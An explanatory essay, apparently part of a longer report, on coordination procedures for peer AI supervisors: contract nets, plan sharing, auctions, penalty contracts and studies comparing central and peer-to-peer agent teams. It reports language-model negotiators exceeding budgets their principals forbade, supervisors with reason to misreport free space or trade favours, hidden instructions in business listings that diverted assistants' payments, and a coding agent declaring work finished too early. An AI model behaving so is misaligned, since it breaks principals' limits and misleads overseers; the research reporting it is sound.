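A program can refuse a reservation once the warehouse is full, but the heads of purchasing and delivery still have to agree on who gets the space. They and the other eight peers also have to decide who takes on work that belongs to no branch, who goes first when two jobs need the same vans, and whose budget covers the loss when a joint job fails. Computer scientists have proposed procedures for such decisions since about 1980. Most were designed for agents that follow fixed rules, so they may work less well when language models negotiate.

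### Announce, bid, award, report

The best-known procedure for handing out tasks is the *contract net*. Smith designed it for networks of computers without a fixed chain of command (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). The computer with a task to hand out is that task's *manager*, and the one that carries it out is the *contractor*. Any computer can take either role, and it can manage one task while working on another.

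Suppose purchasing has bought the 400 sets of garden furniture and needs somewhere to keep the 250 that don't fit in the warehouse. A round among the ten peers would go like this:

1. Purchasing announces the task to the nine other peers. The announcement briefly describes the task (store 250 sets for six weeks), the conditions a bidder has to meet (a dry building), what a bid should contain (the price and the date the space is free) and a deadline for bids (Thursday noon).
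2. Each peer checks whether it meets the conditions and how the task compares with others on offer. Returns bids £900 for half of its sorting hall, and delivery bids £1,200 for renting a shed. The other seven don't reply.
3. Purchasing compares the bids and sends the award to returns, with any details that returns needs to start.
4. Returns moves the furniture and reports to purchasing, both along the way and at the end. Purchasing can cancel the contract, which also cancels anything that returns has subcontracted.

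This round takes 12 messages before the work starts: nine announcements, two bids and one award. If all nine peers had bid, it would have taken 19, the maximum for ten peers. The peers could instead make standing agreements about who stores what for whom, but covering every pair would take 45 agreements. With 20 peers, a round takes at most 39 messages, while covering every pair takes 190 agreements. But a standing agreement avoids a new round for every task, so two branches that exchange the same job every day should agree on it once. Smith allows for this with the *directed contract*, in which a manager that already knows the right contractor sends it the award straight away, and the contractor either accepts or gives a reason for refusing.

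Smith saved messages by making bids binding and by not notifying losing bidders, but both choices would cause trouble in the shop. A computer with several bids outstanding may win several tasks, which then wait in a queue. A queue does little harm to most computations, but returns can't put two lots of furniture in the same half of its hall. The shop could let a winner refuse an award, or it could notify the losers so that they can offer their space elsewhere. Notifying the losers would bring the maximum to 27 messages.

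If nobody bids on a task, the manager can ask every peer to say immediately whether it is busy, doesn't meet the conditions, or ranks the task too low. If the peers are busy, the manager tries again later. If none of them qualifies, it relaxes the conditions. If they all rank the task too low, the manager can wait for them to finish the work they prefer or do the task itself. It can't make anyone bid, so a task that every branch ranks low may remain undone.

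The contract net also assumes that bids are truthful. Smith's computers shared a purpose, such as mapping vehicle traffic with a network of sensors, and had no budgets of their own to protect. But he expected them to assess importance differently, so he thought a single priority number per task would not be enough and let each computer rank the tasks itself.

Moore's classification treats the contract net as centralized because one manager picks the winner. That is true of each task, but across the whole shop the role of manager moves from peer to peer, and if one peer fails, the others can still make contracts. The procedure would bring back something like a central controller only if one branch announced nearly all the work and the other nine depended on its awards.

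### Exchanging plans

Smith thought the contract net was best suited to work that splits into fairly independent parts, with little need for a view of the whole. Storing furniture is such a task, but deciding whether to buy it depends on what delivery already plans to do. For decisions that depend on each other's plans, Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed *partial global planning* in the 1980s. Peers tell each other what they intend to do and look for ways to fit their plans together.

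Each peer first plans its own work and sends the others a summary of the main steps and their expected times. A peer that receives a summary compares it with its own plan to find steps that serve the same larger goal or interfere with each other. It then combines the relevant steps into a joint plan, which is global because it covers more than one peer and partial because it covers only those peers and steps. Finally, it rearranges its own work to match the joint plan and tells the others what has changed.

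For the furniture, purchasing's summary might show 400 sets arriving on Friday. Delivery's plan shows space for 150 sets on Friday and a large dispatch of parcels on Saturday that will free space for another 250. Comparing the two, delivery can see that moving the dispatch to Thursday makes room for all 400 sets. The supervisors could easily have missed this in a round of bidding, because purchasing wouldn't have known to ask for an earlier dispatch.

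However, plans go out of date. While delivery is bringing its dispatch forward, purchasing may already have cut the order to 150 sets in response to delivery's old plan. Another exchange would reveal the mismatch, but peers need to ignore small deviations, or they would spend most of their time negotiating. Exchanges also require many messages. Ten peers need 90 messages to send each other their summaries, but would need only 18 if nine of them sent their summaries to the tenth and each got a joint plan back.

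That tenth peer would be a central planner, and it would become a central controller only if the others could not reject its plan and keep their own. Partial global planning can allow either arrangement, since the designer chooses who sends plans to whom and whose combined plan takes precedence. Sharing plans also requires more trust than bidding does. If a supervisor's summary shows 150 free spaces, every other branch knows where to ask for space, so a supervisor that wants to keep its reserve has a reason to report fewer.

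### Auctions

An auction can get honest bids from peers that don't trust each other, at least in simple cases. In a sealed-bid *second-price auction*, each bidder makes one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three branches value the loading bay on Saturday at £40, £65 and £90 and bid those amounts, the third branch gets the bay and pays £65.

No branch can do better than by bidding its true value, whatever the others do. If the third branch bids less than £90, it still pays £65 if it wins, but it risks losing a bay that would have earned it £25. If the second branch bids more than £65, its own result changes only if it beats the £90 bid, and then it pays £90 for a bay worth £65 to it.

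Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction with these three values 30 times for each of two small Llama models. The right bidder won every time. With one model, the winner always bid 90, but with the other it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Any of those bids would have beaten rivals at 40 and 65, so the right bidder could win without bidding accurately. If the second branch had valued the bay at £85, a bid of 75 could have sent the bay to the wrong branch.

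A supervisor bidding with the owners' money also has no reason to hold back unless its branch has a limited budget and the owners judge it by how well it uses that budget. The owners could give each branch monthly credits that it can spend only on space, vans and loading times. Whoever decides how many credits each branch gets then has a lot of influence, since a branch with twice the credits will usually get more of what it bids for.

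Selling things one at a time causes a further problem when a branch needs several together. Purchasing might pay for five blocks of space and then fail to win the sixth, leaving the other five useless. An auction can take bids for whole bundles instead, but finding the best combination of winning bids gets very slow as the number of possible bundles grows.

The auctioneer can be a short program that only applies a fixed rule. It is a central component because it handles every sale, but it doesn't decide what anyone should do. The credits and the rule, however, are central governance.

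A vote would not need credits, but it would lose the guarantee of honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao recall a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Roughly, when there are three or more options and no payments, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating its preferences under any reasonable voting rule, unless the rule lets one voter decide alone, which would make that voter the shop's central controller.

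### Promises with a price for breaking them

Circumstances can change after agents make a deal, so Sandholm and Lesser, in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed contracts that either side can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. They showed that these contracts can make deals possible when no fully binding contract would suit both sides.

Suppose purchasing wants 50 units of delivery's space next week and would gain £450 from using it. The space will be worth £900 to delivery if there is a rush of orders and £100 if there isn't, and the two are equally likely. Its average value to delivery is therefore £500. Delivery won't give it up for less and purchasing won't pay more than £450, so they can't agree on a binding contract at a fixed price.

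Now suppose purchasing pays £350 for the space, and either side can withdraw for a £150 penalty. If there is a rush, delivery withdraws, pays the £150 penalty and keeps space worth £900. Otherwise it takes the £350.

| | Rush | No rush | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery without a contract | £900 | £100 | £500 |
| Delivery with the contract | £750 | £350 | £550 |
| Purchasing with the contract | £150 | £100 | £125 |

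Both branches do better with the contract, and the space goes to whichever needs it more. The size of the penalty determines how binding the promise is, a point Sandholm and Lesser make more generally in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. In this example, a penalty above £550 would make it worthwhile for delivery to honour the contract even in a rush, so the contract would be effectively binding.

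Each side also has a reason to wait. If purchasing wants to withdraw but suspects that delivery does too, it can wait for delivery to withdraw first, which would release purchasing from the contract and let it collect the penalty. In *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (2002), Sandholm and Lesser show that even when parties hold out like this, all of them do better on average than under binding contracts.

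With many peers, one withdrawal can lead to another. Delivery leaves its contract with purchasing, purchasing then takes the space it had promised to returns, and returns goes back to delivery. *Leveled Commitment Contracting among Myopic Individually Rational Agents* compared several versions of the scheme by experiment and found that such loops must eventually end if penalties rise on a single system-wide clock, but that local clocks don't guarantee this. The shop would need a common clock and a ledger that transfers penalties automatically, but it wouldn't need anyone to judge whether a branch had a good excuse.

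The penalty applies only when a branch withdraws, so the contract needs a separate term for who pays if rain gets into the sorting hall and ruins the furniture.

### Language models as negotiators

Most experiments on negotiating language models have a buyer and a seller bargain over a single purchase. The head of purchasing, however, is responsible for 110 other agents that have to carry out what it agrees to, and it will meet the same nine peers again next week. The experiments are useful for understanding how models handle offers and limits, but much less useful for predicting how supervisors would treat each other over time.

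Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether two agents can find a trade that benefits both. The agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods, which in the shop could be floor space and van hours. One agent got 2 points for each unit of the first good and 1 for each unit of the second, and the other had the opposite values. If they split both goods evenly, they get 300 points in total. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, they get 400.

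When the two Llama models chatted freely, they reached agreement in at least 90% of trials, but the smaller model's agreements earned only 75% of the possible points and the larger model's 76%, about what an even split would give. A fixed format for offers raised the rate of agreement to 100% and the larger model's score to 84%, but the smaller model's score rose only to 76%. When a program checked every message against the rules before passing it on, results varied less from trial to trial.

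In another test, three agents had to agree on who should do which of five tasks, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to their set-up, which required all three to give exactly the same answer within six rounds. The result is still a reason to be cautious about any procedure that needs the consent of all ten peers.

Stronger models negotiate better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the gain that the best possible contract would have produced. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When each extra round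 reduced the value of the deal, they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gain to delay. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, not an estimate of real costs, since two programs may need only seconds for another round.

### Quick offers and unequal bargainers

Timing had a strong effect in the market Microsoft simulated for *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Each customer had an assistant agent, which had to find a restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. Agents for the businesses answered questions and sent proposals. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

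Assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 in the market for contractors, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. By contrast, the order of businesses in search results made little difference to the leading models.

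Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are equally good, but these assistants often failed to find better ones. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

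A contract net run by such models would favour the branch with the fastest supervisor. In Smith's design, a manager may even award the contract before the deadline if it gets a satisfactory bid. The shop could have a program hold all bids until Thursday noon, then show them to purchasing together in random order. This adds some delay, and purchasing's supervisor might still favour the first bid it reads, but bidding sooner would no longer give a branch an advantage.

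Bids can also contain misleading text. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses advertise fake awards or hide instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Bids with only numbers in fixed fields would leave less room for manipulation.

The other main finding is that stronger models get better deals when they bargain with weaker ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, from electronic devices to houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargained with itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.11%. When it bought from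 GPT-3.5, the discount rose to 17.35% and the seller took in 14.13% less money. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer.

Negotiating strength depends on more than general ability. In Liang and Xu's experiments, buyers got 70% of the gain on average when both sides used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, 50% with Google's models and 40% with OpenAI's. Qwen's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept 27% of the gain.

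What mattered most for the split was patience. Economists have a standard model of this, due to Ariel Rubinstein, in which two sides take turns making offers and the gain shrinks with every round. If a share *d*₁ of its value to the first proposer survives each extra round, and a share *d*₂ of its value to the other side, the first proposer gets

(1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

The more patient side has the advantage. If each round of waiting reduces a deal's value by 10% for purchasing and 20% for delivery, purchasing gets 71% when it makes the first offer and 64% when delivery does. Liang and Xu's agents read in their prompts how patient each side was. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. A firm can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is.

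The wording of people's prompts can also affect how agents negotiate. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants refined prompts for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Liang and Xu cite a 2026 study of such a competition, with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, which also found that prompt strategy was a central factor in the results.

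In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real goods for one week on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026), and told Claude beforehand what they wanted to buy and sell. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals totaled just over $4,000 and that agents running on the larger Opus model closed about two more deals each than those running on Haiku. Liang and Xu add that the stronger agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

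When two separate firms negotiate, a weak negotiator loses money for its firm. If purchasing overpays delivery, the owners lose nothing directly because they own both budgets, but they do lose if the space goes to the branch that bargains better instead of the one that needs it more. Giving all ten supervisors the same model and the same instructions about patience would reduce that problem, but they would then also share the model's weaknesses.

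### Deals beyond the limit

A negotiator can also agree to something its principal, the party it acts for, has forbidden. Zhu and colleagues told buyers never to exceed their budget and sellers never to go below the wholesale cost. They tried five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, no deal could respect both limits, so the right choice was to walk away. The table shows how often each model broke its limit.

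| Model | Exceeded the budget as a buyer | Sold below cost as a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The weakest models broke their limits most often, but OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini.

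Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with small budgets. Some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller how much they had. It might therefore be better to give the supervisor a lower target to bargain with, and to keep the real budget limit in a program that checks the final deal.

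The newer models in Liang and Xu's study seldom accepted contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest tier did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier in none. But the models' prompts included the formulas for calculating profit, and the head of purchasing will often have to estimate what a deal is worth. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. Such a check takes so little effort that the shop might as well use it for every model.

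### What the protocols standardize

Two supervisors from different developers need a common format before they can exchange bids. The Model Context Protocol covers only an agent's use of tools, but Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents with each other. According to Albayaydh and Zhao, A2A specifies how an agent describes its abilities on an "Agent Card", how messages are sent, and which states a task can be in, such as submitted, working, completed or rejected.

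Bansal and colleagues list several other protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol also carries messages between agents, and the Agent Network Protocol does so with an emphasis on decentralized and secure communication. Google's Agent Payment Protocol uses signed mandates to handle payments that agents start.

A2A lets agents negotiate by sending messages back and forth about a task, but Albayaydh and Zhao point out that it has no rules to make the result efficient, fair or hard to manipulate. In the furniture example, purchasing could use A2A to find returns and send it the job. The peers would still have to decide when bidding closes, whether a bid is binding and what the penalty is for breaking a promise.

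Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding such rules as an extension. Their bargaining format numbers the offers in order and fixes the deadline at the start. In their auction format, each bidder submits a coded fingerprint of its bid before revealing the bid itself, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. A program between the two agents rejects messages that break the rules. Like the auctioneer, it constrains how the peers bargain but doesn't choose the outcome.

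Supervisors that share a message format can still interpret the same message differently. Smith wanted all computers in a contract net to share a language with defined terms, whereas language models can negotiate in ordinary English. Bădică and colleagues warn that ordinary language is ambiguous and that developers risk re-solving problems that older agent research has already addressed. If returns offers "room for 250", purchasing should check whether it means 250 boxed sets or 250 chairs.

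### When the peers can't agree

Zhu and colleagues saw buyers keep haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. This was especially common among weak models with low budgets. The researchers counted these cases as no deal, which is the simplest kind of *default rule* for deciding in advance what happens if talks fail.

The peers have a default outcome if they fail to agree, even if nobody has written one down. If purchasing and delivery are still negotiating on Friday night, for example, the supplier's offer lapses. The default affects the negotiation because the side that likes it has little reason to compromise. "No purchase without confirmed space" favours delivery, which can get its way by saying nothing, while "Purchases go ahead unless delivery proves there is no space" favours purchasing. A good default is therefore safe but not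 very attractive to either side, such as buying only as many sets as currently fit. Somebody has to write the rule, but the peers can apply it without a controller.

Peers can also take turns deciding disputes. Purchasing could decide its disputes with delivery in odd weeks, and delivery could decide them in even weeks. This is quick and needs no outsider, but it ignores how much is at stake. The head of purchasing could also hold back a doubtful order until its own week. Taking turns brings back very little central control as long as it covers only disputes between those two branches. If one peer decided every dispute in the shop, the shop would have a central controller for a week at a time.

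An arbitrator is more flexible, because it can consider each case. The peers should choose it before a dispute arises, since afterwards each will favour whoever is likely to take its side. They could also require it to pick one of the two final offers unchanged. If purchasing insists on 400 sets and delivery proposes 200 with a rented shed, the arbitrator will probably choose delivery's offer, so purchasing has a reason to ask for less.

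A single arbitrator for all ten branches would be close to the common superior that the shop was designed without. It couldn't start anything, but it would decide the same disputes. A branch with a weak case might also appeal every time, though charging the loser a fee would discourage that. The peers could instead spread the power by having a third peer with no stake judge each dispute. Ten branches form 45 pairs, so each peer would be responsible for four or five pairs. However, peers who judge one another might trade favours, which is a form of collusion between supervisors.

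Finally, the peers can ask a human. Whether this makes the human a central controller depends on how often it happens. In the earlier example based on Garicano's model, one case in 1,000 remained unsettled after both layers of supervisors. If each of the shop's 60,000 actions an hour counted as a case, 60 cases an hour would reach the human, twice as many as one person can properly judge. The human would then control the shop's disputed business, with too little time to do it well. A person can handle a few large disputes a day much better, provided a default settles the smaller ones. The large disputes need a default too, because an offer that expires on Friday is lost if the person doesn't answer until Monday.

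## Central, peer-to-peer and mixed coordination compared

Purchasing and delivery would not need to bargain if they had a common superior, so the shop's owners would want to know whether ten peers do better or worse than one agent in charge. No published experiment seems to answer that directly, but several compare central, peer-to-peer and mixed teams on the same tasks, and developers at two companies have described how their large teams of coding agents behaved. The rankings differ, mostly because the tasks, the models and the agents' ways of checking their own work were different.

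### Who sees what, and who decides

In *central coordination*, one orchestrator assigns the work, receives all the results and makes the decisions, while the other agents see only their own part. In *peer-to-peer coordination*, agents message each other or read a shared record, then decide individually or seek a consensus. In a *mixed arrangement*, supervisors oversee the agents, but the agents also exchange information directly with each other.

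### 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (*Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the study of medical reviewers, is separate work whose first author is also called Kim.) The arrangements were:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose answers a program joined together without comparing them
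- a central orchestrator with three workers
- three peers who debated for three rounds
- a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directed the workers and the workers could also exchange some messages

Across six benchmarks, this made 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone. The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change in that rate for each team.

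| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Central | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |
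| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The +80.8% is a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%. (The last two figures for Terminal-Bench are averages of individual models' results.) On the sixth benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, which tests web research, a single agent succeeded 31.8% of the time. Peers did 9.2% better, the central team did about the same, and independent agents did 35% worse. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

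The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. A question about a company merger splits into regulation, financial filings and effects on operations, so three agents can research these at the same time and an orchestrator can combine what they find. Building a wall in PlanCraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall, in that order. The central team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about those two jobs.

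The choice between central and peer-to-peer coordination mattered much less than the choice between a team and a single agent. Peer-to-peer coordination did better on four benchmarks and central coordination on two, but their success rates never differed by more than about five percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same company in central teams on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored two to five points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. This resembles the result from the medical reviewers, where the strongest model was most useful in the bottom tier.

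### What the figure of 17.2 means

The study's most quoted numbers measure *trace-level error amplification*, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues based this estimate on the tokens in traces, the records of what agents did during a run. A single agent counts as 1.0. Central teams scored 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1, peer teams 7.8 and independent agents 17.2.

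The paper's explanation is that an orchestrator catches mistakes early by checking results before combining them, while debating peers catch fewer. The paper describes the measure in words but gives no formula. Independent agents never message each other, so their extra work presumably comes from mistakes that nobody corrects.

Independent agents failed tasks about 1.18 times as often as single agents, so the 17.2 figure does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks. Their reported average success rates were 37.0% and 46.6% respectively, which correspond to failure rates of 63.0% and 53.4%. Kim and colleagues calculate task-level amplification by dividing a team's failure rate by a single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

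Lower trace-level amplification also didn't bring more success. Peers had almost twice the amplification of central teams but succeeded slightly more often on average, 47.7% of the time against 46.3%. In the study's analysis, amplification had no significant effect after controlling for other features of the coordination. Each arrangement has a single amplification value for all six benchmarks, so the measure can't show which tasks let errors spread.

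### The hybrid and the shop

The hybrid was expensive. It took 44.3 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, 26.1 for peers and 27.7 for a central team. It also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 12.4%, against 3.2% for peers and 1.8% for central teams. Its average success rate was 45.2%, slightly below both. (Its result on Workbench is uncertain, because one passage of the paper puts it close to a single agent's 62.9% and another gives 21%.)

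Of the five arrangements, the hybrid is the most similar to layered supervision by peers, because it has both authority from above and exchange between equals. The similarity is limited, since this hybrid, like most, has an orchestrator at the top and the shop does not. The hybrid's peers are also workers rather than supervisors.

The hybrid may also fail because workers can both settle a question among themselves and leave it to the orchestrator, which can produce different answers. The shop normally avoids this because each dispute goes either to a branch's supervisor or to the peers.

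### A formula that explains about a third

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict how often a configuration will succeed. It uses the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success rate on the task and several measures of coordination. They tested it by dividing the configurations into five groups and predicting the results for each group with the formula fitted to the other four.

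The formula had a *cross-validated R²* of 0.373. This means its squared errors were about 37% smaller than those from predicting the average performance for every configuration, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

A much simpler formula, which used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so information about how the agents coordinated added very little. The results varied considerably between the five groups. Every benchmark could appear in the groups used for fitting, and the formula did poorly at predicting success rates on a benchmark that was left out entirely.

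The formula was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. But for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it ranked the hybrid first every time, and the hybrid was never the best. It predicted that hybrids would succeed 56% of the time, but they succeeded 39% to 44% of the time.

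The paper presents as its most reliable finding that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, though each case involved only 20 tasks. The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. After allowing for similarities within each benchmark, there is still significant evidence that tasks which suit a single agent also tend to suit a team, but not that teams *gain less* on such tasks (*p* = 0.105). Workbench is also an exception, because peers improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

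The study also held the budget constant, so it is a better guide to using a fixed budget than to running a large organization. With *n* agents, the number of turns grew roughly as 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724. For a debate among all ten of the shop's peers, this formula predicts about 157 turns, so each turn would get very little of a fixed budget. But the shop could pay for more reasoning as it added agents, and most of its questions concern only two peers.

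### Fifteen settings between two extremes

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (October 2026), Peng, Lin and colleagues gradually varied the share of peer-to-peer work. They used five agents, all running the same Qwen model, and two existing methods of organizing them. In the central method, a planner selects a worker for each step and reviews the result. In the peer-to-peer method, whichever agent has the task can do it, split it or forward it to another agent.

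A dial *d* runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the central system gets the whole question, and at 1 the peer-to-peer system does. In between, a coordinator splits the question into parts, sends each part to one of the two systems at random, and combines the results. Up to *d* = 0.5 the parts are small, and the chance that a part goes to the peers is 2*d*. Above 0.5 the parts are larger, and the chance is 2*d* − 1. The peers therefore get every part at 0.5 but almost none just above it, so *d* doesn't simply measure the share of peer-to-peer work.

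Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings on five sets of reasoning problems. The agents kept experience from earlier practice questions, which came from BBH in all but one row of the table.

| Test | All central, not split | All peer-to-peer, not split | Best setting in between | Parts sent to peers at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | Almost all |
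| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 50% or almost none (a tie) |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Almost none |
| SMFR (another set of reasoning problems) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Almost none |

No setting was best everywhere. In five of the six rows, one of the settings in between beat both extremes, but the last column shows that the best setting often involved hardly any mixing. On RBench-T and SMFR, nearly every part went to the central system, and on the first MMLU-Pro test every part went to the peers. In all these settings, a coordinator split the question first. Peng and colleagues say the results don't show that mixing caused the improvement, and that splitting may have contributed.

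Mixed coordination may also look better by chance, because the best of 13 settings is likely to look good when results vary between runs. After practice on MMLU-Pro, for example, the two runs of the pure peer-to-peer system scored about 46% and 82%. The central system's 21.7% on BBH is also suspicious, because the score rose to 75% when the coordinator split the questions and sent almost every part to the same system. Perhaps that system had incidental trouble with whole BBH questions.

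Results varied more between runs when the work was divided into larger parts, so delegating "restock the garden department" will probably give less predictable results than delegating "get three quotes for chairs". In all the settings in between, a coordinator divides the work and assembles the answer, so none of them resembles the top of the shop.

### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion from studies that favour an orchestrator. The experiment compared four procedures:

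- *Coordinator*: one agent assigns roles to all the others, who then work at the same time.
- *Sequential*: agents work in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or decides not to take part.
- *Broadcast*: all agents announce what they intend to do, then make a final choice.
- *Shared*: agents see a history of roles from earlier tasks and all choose at once.

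In a pilot with eight agents, a separate language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767, a difference of 14%. With two other models, the difference was about 12%.

So the ranking is only partly reversed. The most autonomous agents did worst, and central coordination came second. The best-performing procedure has no central controller while it runs, but someone imposed its fixed order on all the agents beforehand, which makes it a light form of central governance.

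Sequential's advantage may also have little to do with the absence of a coordinator. Its agents could read each other's finished work, while those under Coordinator worked in parallel and couldn't. Dochkina attributes the result to this access, but the experiment didn't test a coordinator that also passed finished work along. Sequential is also slower, because its agents work in turn. If each of the 16 agents needed a minute, Sequential would take 16 minutes and Coordinator about two.

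A further test compared free choice of roles with fixed roles, and the result depended on model strength. Claude did 3.5% better with free choice, while the weaker GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need rigid structure. But GLM-5 was one of the models that did better under Sequential than under Coordinator, so it may have needed a clear role rather than a central coordinator.

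The tasks were invented for the experiment, and no human checked the grades. The hardest tasks involved conflicts of interest, for example between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance director. These most resemble the dispute between purchasing and delivery, and the results on them were poor. In a separate series with GPT-4.1-mini, quality fell from 0.948 on complicated tasks without such conflicts to 0.614 on tasks with them.

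### Twenty equal agents at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has run hundreds of coding agents on one project. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company began with agents of equal status, which coordinated through a shared file. Each agent used the file to claim a task and update its progress, and had to lock the file before changing it.

Cursor first required agents to lock a shared file before writing to it. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or wrote to the file without it, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents write without a lock, rejecting a change if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the work as a whole.

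Cursor next separated planning from doing. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the versions that followed in more detail. In an early one, a planner wrote a plan, a lead agent assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many problems, but everyone had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then merged planning into the lead agent's job and dropped the judge. With so many duties, the lead agent sometimes stopped at random, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

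In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to sub-planners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker does one task, reports to the planner that requested it, and doesn't communicate with any other agent. Cursor kept this common plan but removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Workers resolved conflicts between their own changes instead.

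According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Cursor attributes the gains more to the division between planners that decide and workers that execute than to parallel work. A lone agent has to track both the overall goal and the current task, and tends to drift on long jobs.

The final system worked for a week on a web browser and at its peak saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour. But Lin later wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software", and Fortune (2026) called such systems buggy, incomplete and expensive. Cursor changed several things between versions and didn't compare them under equal conditions, so nobody can tell how much the hierarchy contributed.

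### A C compiler without an orchestrator

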